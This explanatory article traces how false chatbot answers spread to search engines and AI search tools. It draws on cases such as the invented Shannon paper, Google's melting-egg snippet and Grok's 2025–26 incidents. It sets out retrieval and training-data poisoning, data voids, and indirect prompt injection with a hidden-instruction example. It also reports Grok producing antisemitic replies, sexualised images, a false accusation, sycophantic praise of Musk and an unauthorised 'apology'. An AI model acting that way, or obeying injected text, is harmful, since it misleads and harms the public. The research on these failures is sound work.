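# False answers drawn from public AI bots and repeated by search engines and other AI systems

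## How a bot's public answer can become another system's source

Most conversations with chatbots are private, but some AI answers appear where anyone can read them. Users of the social network X can ask the chatbot Grok a question in a post, and Grok replies underneath with its own post. Some question-and-answer sites show an AI answer next to the human ones. ChatGPT and several other chatbots let users publish a chat as a web page (a shared conversation page). A public-facing bot is an AI system whose answers appear on public pages like these.

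Search engines copy web pages that contain bots' public answers, and so do companies that collect text to train new models. AI search tools, which search the web and write one answer with citations, also draw on these pages. Another system can therefore repeat a bot's false answer as fact. This has happened by accident at least once, when Microsoft's Bing presented as real a paper that chatbots had made up and attributed to the mathematician Claude Shannon. It is harder to say whether someone could cause this on purpose, and how reliably, because it depends on a chain of events and most of the evidence concerns only part of that chain.

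### The five steps

This section uses a harmless, made-up example, the claim that villagers in the fictional village of Nether Quell have held a spoon race every May since 1741. Five things have to happen for this claim to reach a stranger as fact through a bot.

1. Someone elicits the false answer. A user frames a question, or the material that the bot reads before it replies, so that the bot describes the race as real. The result is an elicited answer.
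2. The bot publishes the answer on a page that anyone can open.
3. A crawler, a program that collects web pages for a search engine or a training dataset, copies the page.
4. A second system takes the page in. Either it retrieves the page when somebody asks about Nether Quell, or its developer trains a model on the text.
5. The second system states the claim as fact. A stranger planning a trip asks what goes on in Nether Quell in May, and reads about a spoon race with nearly three centuries of history.

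The chain breaks if any step fails. For illustration, if each of the five steps had an independent 50% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed about once in 32 attempts. A single attempt would probably fail, but someone who could easily make many attempts would be much more likely to succeed at least once.

Anybody can write on a blog that Nether Quell has a spoon race, and a crawler can collect that blog as easily as a bot's public answer. The bot may make a difference in two ways. Its answer can appear on a large, heavily visited site, and it looks like the word of a third party, whereas the blog post is plainly the blogger's own claim. How much either matters is an empirical question, and many of the experiments cannot settle it because the researchers wrote the false pages themselves and so began at step 3. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues,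 2026) and *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) both used this approach.

Guerra and colleagues sort retrieved pages into four outcomes, which help distinguish steps 4 and 5, two steps that are easy to confuse. The answer may contain the page's content without a link ("used"), the content with a link ("cited"), a link without the content ("listed"), or neither ("absent"). The researchers count the first three as successes for an attacker. In the five-step chain, a page that is only listed reaches step 4 but not step 5, because the reader has seen a link but no claim. An answer that repeats the claim with a warning about its source only partly reaches step 5.

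### Retrieval, training and people

Retrieval is the fastest of the automatic routes. When somebody types a question, a search engine looks in an index, a searchable store of pages it collected earlier. Google's guide for site owners describes three stages. First, a crawler discovers and downloads pages, often by following links from pages it already knows or by using lists that site owners submit. It cannot reach some pages that require a login, and site owners can tell it not to crawl their pages. Next, Google's software analyses the text, groups near-identical pages, picks one to represent each group and may store it in the index. Finally, when a query arrives, the software finds matching pages and ranks them by hundreds of factors. Google does not guarantee that a page will get through any of these stages. A bot's reply about Nether Quell might never enter the index, because no known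 page links to it or because the software rates it as low in quality.

An AI search tool adds a language model to a search engine. As Liu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, the tool rewrites the user's question as search queries, a search system returns candidate pages, a ranking component scores them, and the model writes an answer from the top-ranked passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model's training data need not have mentioned Nether Quell. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, notes that retrieval lets developers change what a system can draw on without retraining it. Some tools also fetch web pages when a user's question calls for it, which combines steps 3 and 4. OpenAI and Anthropic each run a separate program for this.

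Liu and colleagues published posts on topics that included an invented concept and an invented product, then asked ten AI search tools about them every day. Among the tools that cited the posts, the first citation took from 24 hours to more than five days to appear. In a separate trial, the researchers paid a marketing firm to post articles on another invented topic, and one tool cited an article within an hour of delivery. They deleted their own posts after the eleventh day, but some tools were still citing them when the measurements ended on day 15.

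By contrast, *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a median cited-page age of 5.1 months for Claude and 8.0 months for ChatGPT, in a sample of about 101,000 citations with usable dates. The two results are compatible, since retrieval can pick up a page within hours to days even if most cited pages are much older. An invented concept has no older pages, so the new post is all a tool can find. On an established subject, a day-old bot reply competes with years of existing writing.

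Training is slower. A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. NIST cites a published estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nobody can write or read through that much text by hand, so developers scrape it from the public web. They then tune the model on much smaller sets of example answers and human ratings.

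Training on a page changes a model's parameters slightly, rather than storing the page as an index does, so one mention of a spoon race among trillions of tokens may leave no usable trace. How much publicly posted text reaches a training set can only be estimated. If the model does retain the claim, however, the reader has no link to follow, and deleting the original page changes nothing in the model. The process normally takes months, because the developer has to collect the page, filter the data, and train, test and release the model. A page that appears after collection has ended must wait for the next round. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes a possible loop in which the errors of today's AI systems pollute the training data of later ones.

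The same page can be used for both search and training. OpenAI has a separate crawler for each, and site owners can block either one. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use the results of a single crawl for both purposes.

The remaining route is through people. A journalist, blogger or Wikipedia editor reads the bot's reply and repeats it, which can take minutes or never happen. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes how quickly a rumour spread in a case that involved no bot. After a shooting in Texas in 2017, people spread a false claim about the gunman's politics on Twitter and Reddit, and within hours it was in a Newsweek headline. The headline attributed the claim to far-right media, but search results cut off the attribution.

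News coverage also affects the automatic routes, because search engines give news sites more weight, as Golebiewski and boyd point out. Once a newspaper has mentioned the Nether Quell spoon race, even to make fun of it, an AI search tool can use the newspaper as its source, which looks more reliable than the bot's reply.

### Poisoning, injection, voids and plain mistakes

Bots can make false claims that no person introduced. A traveller asks in good faith which day is market day in Nether Quell, and the bot, which has no information about it, answers Thursday. This is an unprompted error, or what people call a hallucination. Shao classes such errors as the falsehoods over which people have the least control, and distinguishes them from those that people start through deliberate deception or flawed prompts. An unprompted error skips step 1 but can still go through steps 2 to 5.

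Retrieval poisoning means placing false or slanted text where an AI system will find it when it answers a question. Someone puts up a page about the spoon race, an AI search tool retrieves it, and the answer repeats it. The fault is in the source, so the model may have summarised the page perfectly. NIST calls this knowledge base poisoning, and *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls it evidence corpus poisoning. Much of the research behind those terms assumes that an attacker can insert documents directly into the store a system searches. Liu and colleagues stress that posting on a public site requires no such access. A bot's public answer is an example of such a post.

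Training-data poisoning means placing text where a developer will collect it and train a model on it, to change the model's output. Suppose someone scatters mentions of the spoon race around the web, and a model released the following year gives the date 1741 with its web search switched off. Because search is off, the claim must come from the model itself, which distinguishes this kind of poisoning from the kind that works through web search.

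In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a page on the history of Nether Quell might contain a hidden line telling AI systems to mention the spoon race in every summary. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in one stream, with no reliable boundary between them. A poisoned page differs in that it works by looking like ordinary evidence.

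Injections are already on the web, but they are rare. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. They searched for known patterns of wording, so the true number is probably higher. Site operators had added about four fifths of the injections themselves, and fewer than 2% came from user-generated content such as comments. When the researchers tested 13 models, the highest rate of following injected instructions was 8%, among smaller models reading plain text.

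Golebiewski and boyd coined the term "data void" for searches on which the available material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Attackers can exploit these voids, which can also lead to false answers by accident. One of Golebiewski and boyd's examples is a real Texan community of roughly 500 people. Search engines reported tens of thousands of results for its name, but the first page held mostly text that websites generate automatically for every town in the country. Nether Quell is an extreme case because a single page can supply the whole answer. Voids can also appear suddenly when news breaks in a place nobody had been searching for. On an ordinary results page, a careful reader might notice the odd mix of blogs and forums. Guerra and colleagues argue that an AI-written answer hides those warning signs, which would make the same void more dangerous.

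These categories overlap in practice. An elicited answer about the spoon race becomes retrieval poisoning once a crawler collects it. The answer is also in a data void, and whoever elicited it may have used an injection.

### What to ask of each case

The evidence on all this is uneven, and headlines about "poisoned" AI tend to flatten it. Three questions help.

A screenshot of a bot saying something false shows either that step 1 happened or that the bot made an unprompted error. If the page was public, the screenshot also establishes step 2, but it doesn't show whether a crawler ever visited the page. When an AI search tool repeats a planted blog post, that establishes steps 3 to 5 for the blog post, but is evidence about a bot's answer only by analogy.

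The page itself seldom shows whether anyone intended the result. Liu and colleagues point out that a cited page may come from routine marketing or from a paid campaign, and the answer normally shows only the link. Someone can also intend only part of the chain. A person who coaxes a bot into a silly reply to amuse friends intends steps 1 and 2, but may never have thought about crawlers.

The evidence comes from incidents, live tests and simulations. An incident is something that happened in ordinary use and that somebody noticed afterwards. It proves that a false answer can spread this way, but gives little idea of how often, since nobody counts the false answers that were never repeated. In a live test, researchers place harmless material on the real web and question real products. Liu and colleagues first checked how much the tools already returned on their invented topics, then planted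 distinctive details so that they could trace a later appearance to their own posts. However, invented topics make it easier for planted material to be repeated. In a simulation, researchers build their own version of part of the system, such as a small model that they train on doctored text. This lets them repeat the experiment freely and vary one thing at a time. But a simulation usually assumes that the false text has already reached the index or the training set, and it is often uncertain whether a bot's public answer would get that far.

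## False chatbot answers that search engines repeated by accident

### A paper that Claude Shannon never wrote

In July 2023 Daniel Griffin, an information science researcher, ran what he called a "hallucination test" by asking several chatbots about a 1948 paper on searching that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, never wrote. Chatbots described the paper anyway, and Griffin posted two of their answers on his blog with a warning that they were false, as Sims (2023) recounts in *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI*.

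On 29 September Griffin said on X that his links to the chats seemed to have "poisoned" Bing. Microsoft's search engine was now presenting the paper as real. Google's chatbot Bard made the same mistake, and neither company's results showed users that the information came from a chatbot.

Software could read Griffin's warning too. *Fact check schemas for my Claude Shannon hallucination test page* (Griffin, 2023) gives the code behind it, written in a standard format called ClaimReview. A fact-checker enters a claim and a verdict, which search engines can read. Griffin's verdict was "False", and the label is dated 5 July, about twelve weeks before he reported Bing's error.

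Sims describes the disclaimer as an attempt to keep the page out of search indexes, but a ClaimReview label can't do that. It records a verdict that a search engine may use or ignore, and keeping a page out of an index takes a separate instruction. Once Bing had indexed the page, it could still leave out the warning when it wrote its answer. A fluent summary of Shannon's paper closely matches a question about that paper, so an AI search tool is likely to pick that passage. If the sentence that calls the summary false is in a different passage, the tool may omit it. This probably explains Bing's error, though the explanation is not documented.

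AI search tools did lose context in this way at the time. Memon and West (2024), in *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, describe a November 2023 test of Google's experimental AI search. They entered a misspelt query about problems with abortion, and the tool presented a Texas newspaper's figures on infection and bleeding as risks of abortion. The newspaper had reported nearly the reverse. Its figures were for women whose waters had broken early and who waited, compared with women who had ended the pregnancy. The tool repeated the numbers accurately but left out the sentence that put them in context.

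Microsoft corrected Bing's answer about Shannon, but correcting one answer would not prevent similar errors on other obscure subjects. The company suggested that such errors are more likely in data voids, which are subjects people have written little about online.

The case covers all five steps of the chain, with some qualifications. Griffin deliberately got the false answers as a test, and only their spread was accidental. He also republished them himself, so it is unclear how much the bots' own pages mattered. On 1 October he added the addresses of four shared conversation pages where the claim appeared, on ChatGPT, Pi, Perplexity and Poe, to his label. Bing could have taken the claim from the blog, from one of those pages, or from both. Sims warned that the episode offered a blueprint for people who want to spread falsehoods deliberately, and this may be true, at least for subjects as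 obscure as an invented paper.

### Eggs, Kenya and glass

Google repeated a bot's false claim about melting eggs without a blogger passing it on first. On 25 September 2023, Tyler Glaiel, a programmer and game designer, posted a screenshot of a Google search asking whether you can melt eggs. Google displayed a featured snippet, an extract that its software selects automatically from a web page, above the ordinary results. The snippet read, "Yes, an egg can be melted."

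The extract came from Quora, a question-and-answer site that had begun putting an AI-generated answer above the human ones. Google's software used the bot's answer even though, according to We Got This Covered's *Can you melt eggs?*, a person had answered correctly just below it, explaining that heating an egg is not like melting ice or metal. The news site Ars Technica ran the same search and got the same result, which rules out a doctored screenshot.

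This is a direct example of steps 2 to 5. Quora's bot published an answer, Google's crawler collected it, and Google showed it to a stranger as fact. Nothing suggests that anyone deliberately caused the mistake. Google's experimental AI search also told users that they could melt an egg in a microwave or on a stove, but that is weaker evidence because the tool may have made the same mistake independently instead of taking it from Quora's page.

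Two other false answers came from Emergent Mind, a website that Matt Mazur set up to teach people about AI. Early in 2023 the site, then under another name, posted an answer in which ChatGPT said that no African country's name begins with K, although Kenya's does. Mazur (2023) explains in *Emergent Mind finally went viral* that the example was meant to show that people should not trust ChatGPT blindly. By August Google was quoting ChatGPT's claim in an answer box. A screenshot on Twitter drew more than 133,000 likes.

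Mazur left the page up, saying it was Google's job to keep false information out of the box. *Emergent Mind in The Atlantic* (Mazur, 2023) quotes the magazine's report that the box had switched to citing Hacker News, a technology forum where a user had copied out the passage. After that, deleting the original might not have removed the answer. Google told The Atlantic that it intervenes manually when an extract breaks its policies, for example with hate speech, but leaves harmless errors alone and works on the underlying software. The K answer was still appearing in mid-November, three months after the screenshot.

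A more dangerous extract disappeared much faster. On 13 and 14 November 2023, the British fact-checkers Full Fact found two Google answer boxes that recommended eating glass, one of them for weight loss (*Google snippets falsely claimed eating glass has health benefits*, 2023). Both quoted Emergent Mind. Mazur said that an early version of ChatGPT had produced the passages when someone asked it to lie about the subject. Full Fact could not confirm this, because ChatGPT refused the same request a year later. Full Fact contacted Google and Mazur, who deleted the page and asked Google to remove it from the index. Both boxes had gone by 15 November, but it isn't clear whether this was because of Google's policy or Mazur's deletion.

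In the glass case, as in the Shannon case, someone deliberately got a chatbot to say something false and published the result as an example, apparently without intending to fool a search engine. An answer box shows a few sentences from a page, so its readers don't see that the page is a collection of chatbot mistakes.

### When the article about the mistake becomes the source

Accounts differ on how Google's answer about melting eggs changed after the error was reported. We Got This Covered reports that it changed to "No, eggs cannot be melted" after Google indexed Ars Technica's article about the error. A social media user, misty, tried the search after reading an article about the mistake and found that the answer was still yes, but with Ars Technica's article now listed as the source.

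In both accounts, the box had begun to draw on an article about its own error, and they differ only on which sentence it took. Both could be right, though misty's version is a single user's report. Google's boxes change from day to day and from search to search, and Mazur saw the K answer only some of the time. An article correcting a false answer also has to quote it, so software that extracts one sentence can pick either the false answer or the correction.

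Something similar happened in 2024 with Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that now appear above many of its search results. One summary was widely ridiculed for telling people to put glue on pizza. Fortune (2024), citing The Verge, reports that Google later gave the same advice when users asked how much glue to add, this time citing a Business Insider article about the original mistake.

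The earliest loop of this kind was also the longest. In March 2023, Bing's chatbot was telling people that Google had shut down Bard, as the software developer Simon Willison (2023) noted. The claim began as a joke on Hacker News. When asked about its future, Bard cited the joke and said it had already been shut down. A user posted that answer on Twitter, a news article discussed the tweet, and Bing cited the article as evidence.

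News coverage of a mistake can do harm, but it can also help, as it did if the answer box about eggs really changed to "No". Keeping chatbot transcripts out of answer boxes is one possible defence, but it would not have stopped Bing from misreading a news story.

### The Google update that never happened

Memon and West expected such loops to become more common. They noted that Google was already indexing answers from Poe, Quora's chatbot service, by January 2024. They also showed why a false answer on an obscure subject doesn't prove that one system has copied another. When they asked two AI search tools, Perplexity and Arc Search, about a theory Memon and West had invented, both tools described it confidently and gave citations that didn't support the description. To establish that a tool has repeated a claim, someone has to find the claim on the pages it cites.

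In 2025, Lily Ray, a consultant in search engine optimisation (SEO, the work of getting websites to rank well), asked Perplexity for the latest news in her field. It described a "Perspective" core update that Google had supposedly released that September. Core updates are broad changes to how Google ranks pages, and people in SEO follow them closely because a business can lose much of its traffic after one. In *The AI Slop Loop* (Ray, 2026), she writes that she doubted the answer at once because Google had not named its core updates for years and a real one would have filled her inbox. Perplexity cited two SEO agency blog posts that contained the invented details, and Ray judged both to be AI-written.

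Ray publicised the error, and Perplexity's chief executive brought his head of search into the discussion. Months later, answers from ChatGPT and Google's two AI search products still presented the supposed update as real and described how it had changed the rankings. When Ray pressed one of the models, its reply seemed to acknowledge that no such update had taken place.

Ray's theory is that an AI made up the detail in one article, and that other sites, which use AI to rewrite whatever they find, copied it until the claim had several citations. She argues that AI search tools then treat repetition as agreement. The theory fits what she saw, but she did not trace the claim to its first appearance, and a person could have started it. When Ray planted another invented update in January 2026, AI search tools repeated it from a single page, so a false claim does not need many copies.

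She also writes that the false articles have become part of the models' training data. They may have, but the tools she tested search the web and the articles were still online, so retrieval alone could explain every answer she reports. Testing the models with search switched off would be a better check.

Unlike the egg case, the invented update came from blog posts rather than a public-facing bot's replies, but it shows how long an error can last after an expert has pointed it out. Part of the reason may be that people start searching as soon as they suspect an update, before anyone knows much. During a real core update in March 2026, while Google was still rolling it out, Ray found AI-written articles that claimed to list the winners and losers but did not name a single site.

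The tools had improved by then, at least for people who paid. When asked about the March update, ChatGPT's best model at the time searched for pages by two recognised experts. But most people were using free models, which Ray considers less reliable. Readers also can't always verify an answer by checking its links. Ray cites a New York Times investigation in which 91% of AI Overviews were accurate, but in 56% of the accurate ones the linked pages did not fully support the answer.

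### How often AI search tools cite AI-written pages

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) of Northwestern University tried to measure how much AI-written text these tools draw on, which individual cases can't show. They took 712 English-language questions on politics, health and the environment from two collections of people's queries to AI search tools. They submitted each one to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the ordinary web pages, to see what users see. About 91% of the 2,848 answers included citations, which led to 26,266 different web addresses.

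The researchers' software could extract text from 19,154 of these. The rest included PDFs, videos, images and pages that had since disappeared. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, classed 3,056 of the readable pages, or 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-written. If none of the unreadable ones were AI-written, the share of all cited addresses would be about 12%.

Allaham and Diakopoulos put the share at about 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

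These figures depend on the accuracy of the detector, Pangram. In the researchers' tests, it correctly classified 200 texts written by people and 200 that the researchers had generated with recent models. But it classed as human about 31% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. The researchers assumed, but could not confirm, that AI wrote all 105. If it did, and if Pangram missed AI-written pages at the same rate and raised no false alarms, the true AI-written share of the readable pages would be about 23%.

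The first test may understate the risk of false alarms, because all its human texts dated from before 2022, when few people used AI to polish their prose. Today a scientist may write a paper and have a chatbot correct the English, and it is unclear how a detector should classify the result. Partly for this reason, the researchers left out 283 pages that Pangram marked only as "possibly AI". They also ran a second detector, GPTZero, on the 105 articles, and its results matched Pangram's on 82% of them, so another detector might have given a noticeably different total.

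AI-written pages can be accurate. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether these pages were, and they note that AI-written text is not necessarily of low quality. Some of it was on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers. They also counted citations without checking whether each answer repeated what the cited page claimed, so the audit measures step 4 of the chain but not step 5.

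A person may also have posted the AI-written text. A company may have used AI to fill its website, or a Reddit user may have pasted in a chatbot's reply. The 3,056 pages came from 1,754 sites, two thirds of which contributed only one page. Factually, the site that most resembles a public-facing bot, accounted for 28 pages, or just under 1%. It calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and warns on its homepage that it is not perfect.

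## Grok's posts as a source for newsrooms and for Grok itself

X users can get a public reply from Grok by tagging @grok in a post. In March 2025, heise online reported the feature as new in *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues found in *Grok in the Wild* (2026) that more than 7.1 million posts tagged @grok in the last week of August 2025.

A user's request and Grok's reply are separate posts. Mei and colleagues sampled 41,735 exchanges between August and November 2025. In about half of them, the user had tagged Grok well down an existing thread, and fewer than one in ten requests started a conversation. A reply may therefore reflect the posts above it as well as the request. Some users also ask several questions to lead Grok towards the conclusion they want, so even the request just above a reply may not explain that reply.

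Anyone who opens the thread can read all of this, but a screenshot or quotation may contain only the reply, so the reader cannot tell whether the user asked an open question, dictated the answer or wanted a joke. Bing similarly omitted Griffin's warning about the Shannon paper when it drew on the false description. Mei and colleagues saw users quote old Grok replies to support later arguments. The researchers also found that they could no longer retrieve 15% of the replies after 48 hours, and a spot check suggested that in most of these cases the request was unavailable too.

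Grok answered about 62% of requests. Half of its replies had 20 views or fewer after two days, while the posts at the top of the sampled conversations had a median of about 39,000 views. A false answer usually spreads widely only if someone passes it on, as journalists did in January 2026.

### An apology on request

Around the turn of the year, X users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and Grok was posting the altered images publicly. One user then asked Grok for a heartfelt apology that explained what had happened. Grok replied with a letter signed "Grok". The letter expressed deep regret for an image of two young girls posted on 28 December, attributed the image to a failure in safeguards, and said that xAI, which makes Grok, was reviewing the matter.

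Under the apology, someone also asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok wrote one. This second letter dismissed the image as "just pixels" and told anyone upset to log off. Other users had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from Star Wars. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* prints both letters to make the point that Grok will generate almost any text a user requests. Since the two letters contradict each other and came from the same account, neither is evidence of what anyone at xAI thought.

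The apology was the post that made the news. Molloy (2026), in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, collected the headlines, including Newsweek's "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". Engadget, however, put the word "apology" in quotation marks. Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, also named The Hill, The Guardian, Yahoo News and local NBC and CBS affiliates as outlets that had quoted Grok as apologising. According to Techdirt, most of the coverage did not mention that Grok had been asked for a heartfelt apology.

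Reuters made a slightly different mistake. Its 2 January report, *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (Mishra and Sriram, 2026), quoted other replies from Grok, not the letter. In one, Grok said that "we" had identified "lapses in safeguards" and were "urgently fixing" them. Futurism notes that Grok was answering a user who had spent days raising the problem with it. Techdirt is not quite right to include Reuters among the outlets that reported an apology, but Molloy's objection covers both kinds of story. A reader who sees "Grok says" will assume that someone at xAI has found the fault and is dealing with it.

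Reporters had some reason to be confused, because xAI does make announcements from Grok's account. It had posted a long apology there in July 2025, as Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. The company's statements and the bot's replies therefore appear under the same name, and the "we" in the January reply sounded like a spokesperson. CTV News, which ran the Reuters story, asked xAI whether a person or an AI had written the statement. xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies", as it had to Reuters.

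Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), published on the same day as the Reuters story, reported what others had missed, that a user's request had generated the apology and that xAI had not posted it. Ars Technica also checked the feeds of Grok, xAI, Musk and the X Safety account and found no official acknowledgement of the problem. Even so, the article's opening sentence described Grok as "admitting" to the images, and Lorenz counted Ars Technica among the outlets that had quoted the bot as apologising.

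X Safety gave the first official response on Saturday 3 January. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM [child sexual abuse material]; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X Safety blamed the users who had requested the images, warned them of suspension and legal consequences, and did not apologise for how Grok worked. Musk likewise wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would be treated like people who uploaded it, according to PTI's *Elon Musk's X to remove illegal content, permanently ban offending users*. Lorenz wrote on 6 January that nobody at xAI had issued any sort of statement, which overlooks these posts, though she was right that nobody had apologised. On 14 January, Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images, according to Lawfare.

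The company thus blamed users, whereas Grok's letter had blamed the safeguards. Several days later, Techdirt saw no sign of the "urgent" repairs or any other change, and cited Wired's count of at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok published in under five minutes. X did restrict image generation to some paying users on 8 January, and later announced that it would block requests to Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing, as The New York Times (2026) reported. These changes do not make Grok's earlier replies reliable, because nothing suggests that it had any information about the company's plans when it generated them.

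Techdirt argues that a language model cannot apologise or confess, because it only produces plausible text in response to a prompt. Molloy adds that headlines reporting such apologies let executives avoid questions while their product appears to take the blame. Whether or not Grok feels anything, it is a bot that answers strangers' requests and has no authority to apologise on xAI's behalf.

Lorenz quotes Casey Newton, a technology journalist, who had some sympathy for the reporters because they had asked for comment, received an insult, and had nothing else to print. This explains why they used Grok's reply, but not why they left out the request that prompted it. Molloy would have put the company's refusal to answer in the headline. Reporters could also have quoted both letters, as Techdirt did, so that readers could see immediately how much weight to give either one.

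In the five-step chain, a user elicited the answer, Grok published it, and newsrooms then collected and repeated it, as a crawler and an AI search tool would. They also moved the claim from a reply that few people might have seen to sites that search engines favour. It is unknown whether an AI search tool later told anyone that xAI had apologised, but it would have had many pages to cite.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

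In January, a user openly asked Grok for an apology. Six months earlier, according to xAI, Grok had picked up its tone from the posts around the request it was answering.

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". By the following Tuesday it was praising Hitler, producing stereotypes about Jews and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* describes neo-Nazi accounts goading the bot into worse statements, and one user who asked it to choose a historical figure to "deal with" Jewish people. In another widely viewed thread, Grok claimed that a woman in a screenshot owned a particular X account and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in that month's Texas floods. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from as early as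 2021, and the X account seemed unrelated to her.

xAI explained itself on Saturday 12 July. The company said that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* relates. Gold quotes several of them. One told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. Another told it to answer like a human and be engaging. On xAI's account, these led Grok to give priority to matching the earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones, when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

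xAI said the update was live for 16 hours, which means it would have ended at about 3 pm on 8 July. That fits what NPR observed, which was that Grok seemed to stop giving public text answers that Tuesday afternoon.

NPR pointed to another possible cause. Over the weekend, xAI had added an instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it removed the instruction that Tuesday. Both explanations could be true, since this instruction may have widened what Grok would say while the others made it imitate the posts it was replying to. Outsiders cannot determine how much each contributed, because they can read the instructions xAI publishes but cannot check that the running system received exactly those.

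If xAI's account is right, someone could influence Grok's reply to another user by posting earlier in the thread. Scammers have exploited the bot's reading of nearby material to make it repeat links. xAI's instructions, the user's question and strangers' posts could all have shaped one of the antisemitic replies, and a reader could not tell from its text how much each contributed. A person who later saw the reply on its own might conclude that Grok had volunteered it.

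### How Grok found its own meme

xAI deleted many of the posts, but by then "MechaHitler" had become a joke all over the internet. Within days, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, which could search the web. On 13 July, Riley Goodside posted that the most expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, had given its surname as "Hitler" with no other text, as *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* reports.

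xAI confirmed the connection two days later. Willison (2025) reproduces its statement, which explains that Grok has no surname, so the model searched the internet for one and picked up the viral meme about "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports the same explanation. This makes the episode an unusually complete example of the five-step chain, with Grok at both ends:

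1. Under the faulty update, and with users egging it on, Grok produced the name "MechaHitler".
2. It did so in public replies on X.
3. People repeated the name in posts and articles, and a search system made some of this material available. The first copying was therefore partly human.
4. Somebody asked Grok 4 for its surname, and the model's search returned the meme.
5. Grok 4 stated the surname as a fact, leaving out that it came from a joke about an earlier malfunction.

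Some of these steps are better documented than others. Journalists saw the original replies, and Goodside published the final answer. The only evidence of a link between them is a statement from xAI, which did not identify the pages that the search had found. The two reports of that statement do not independently confirm it. Still, the explanation is plausible, and xAI had little to gain from inventing it, since it ties a new and expensive product to an embarrassing failure from the previous week.

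The case also fits what Golebiewski and boyd describe as a data void. Grok has no surname, so no accurate page could give one. The only material that linked Grok to anything resembling a surname came from the scandal. Deleting the original posts did not help, because there were copies elsewhere. Once Goodside's screenshot circulated, there was one more page connecting Grok with Hitler for later searches to find.

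There is more direct evidence of a related behavior in Grok 4. When users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it often looked up Musk's posts on that subject. Willison and others reproduced this, and The Decoder describes how the search for Musk's posts appears in the model's displayed reasoning. Grok 4 consulted his posts when asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, but when asked whom "one" should support, it drew on a range of sources and set out arguments on both sides. It did not search for Musk's posts when asked about the best type of mango.

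xAI's statement gave a similar explanation for both problems. The model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, knew that xAI had made it, and searched for the views of xAI or Musk so as to agree with them. In each case a question about Grok itself sent the model to the web for an answer that it did not have.

### What xAI told Grok about its past posts

xAI responded by rewriting Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's question. Willison documents two changes. The first required answers to come from independent analysis and "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". In the second, which dealt with the surname, xAI told the model that for questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and that it should avoid searching for them. xAI later added "even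 when asked".

This is a direct attempt to break the loop at step 4 by keeping the bot away from pages about itself. It should help with surnames, but third-party sources are sometimes the right ones. If a user wants to know what went wrong with Grok on 8 July 2025, the best answers are in news reports, and a model trained before that date has no information about it in its training data. A model that followed the instruction strictly would have to guess or give no answer.

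The two changes also cover only part of the problem. The first concerns Grok's past beliefs, and the second questions about Grok. Neither clearly applies if someone asks about the history of a village and the search returns an old Grok reply on the subject, presented as fact.

### Plain questions about Elon Musk

In November 2025, Grok's public replies began to praise Musk without restraint. They rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, and picked him to beat the boxer Mike Tyson in a fight. They also chose him over the star quarterback Peyton Manning for the 1998 NFL draft. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok also described him as potentially a better communist than Stalin.

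Musk wrote that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means wording a request to get an AI system to say something its makers did not intend. His explanation has some merit. The question of whether Musk would have made a good communist was not sincere, and once users noticed the pattern, they plainly looked for increasingly silly comparisons. A reader who saw only the most extreme replies would not know that users had chosen those subjects for a laugh.

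Reporters replied that the questions were often ordinary. Engadget cites one that asked who was the single greatest person in modern history, and Grok named Musk. The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* also describes many of the prompts as open-ended. The user who asked for a heartfelt apology had specified the answer in advance, but a question about the greatest person in history leaves the answer open, as does a choice between two athletes, even if the premise is absurd.

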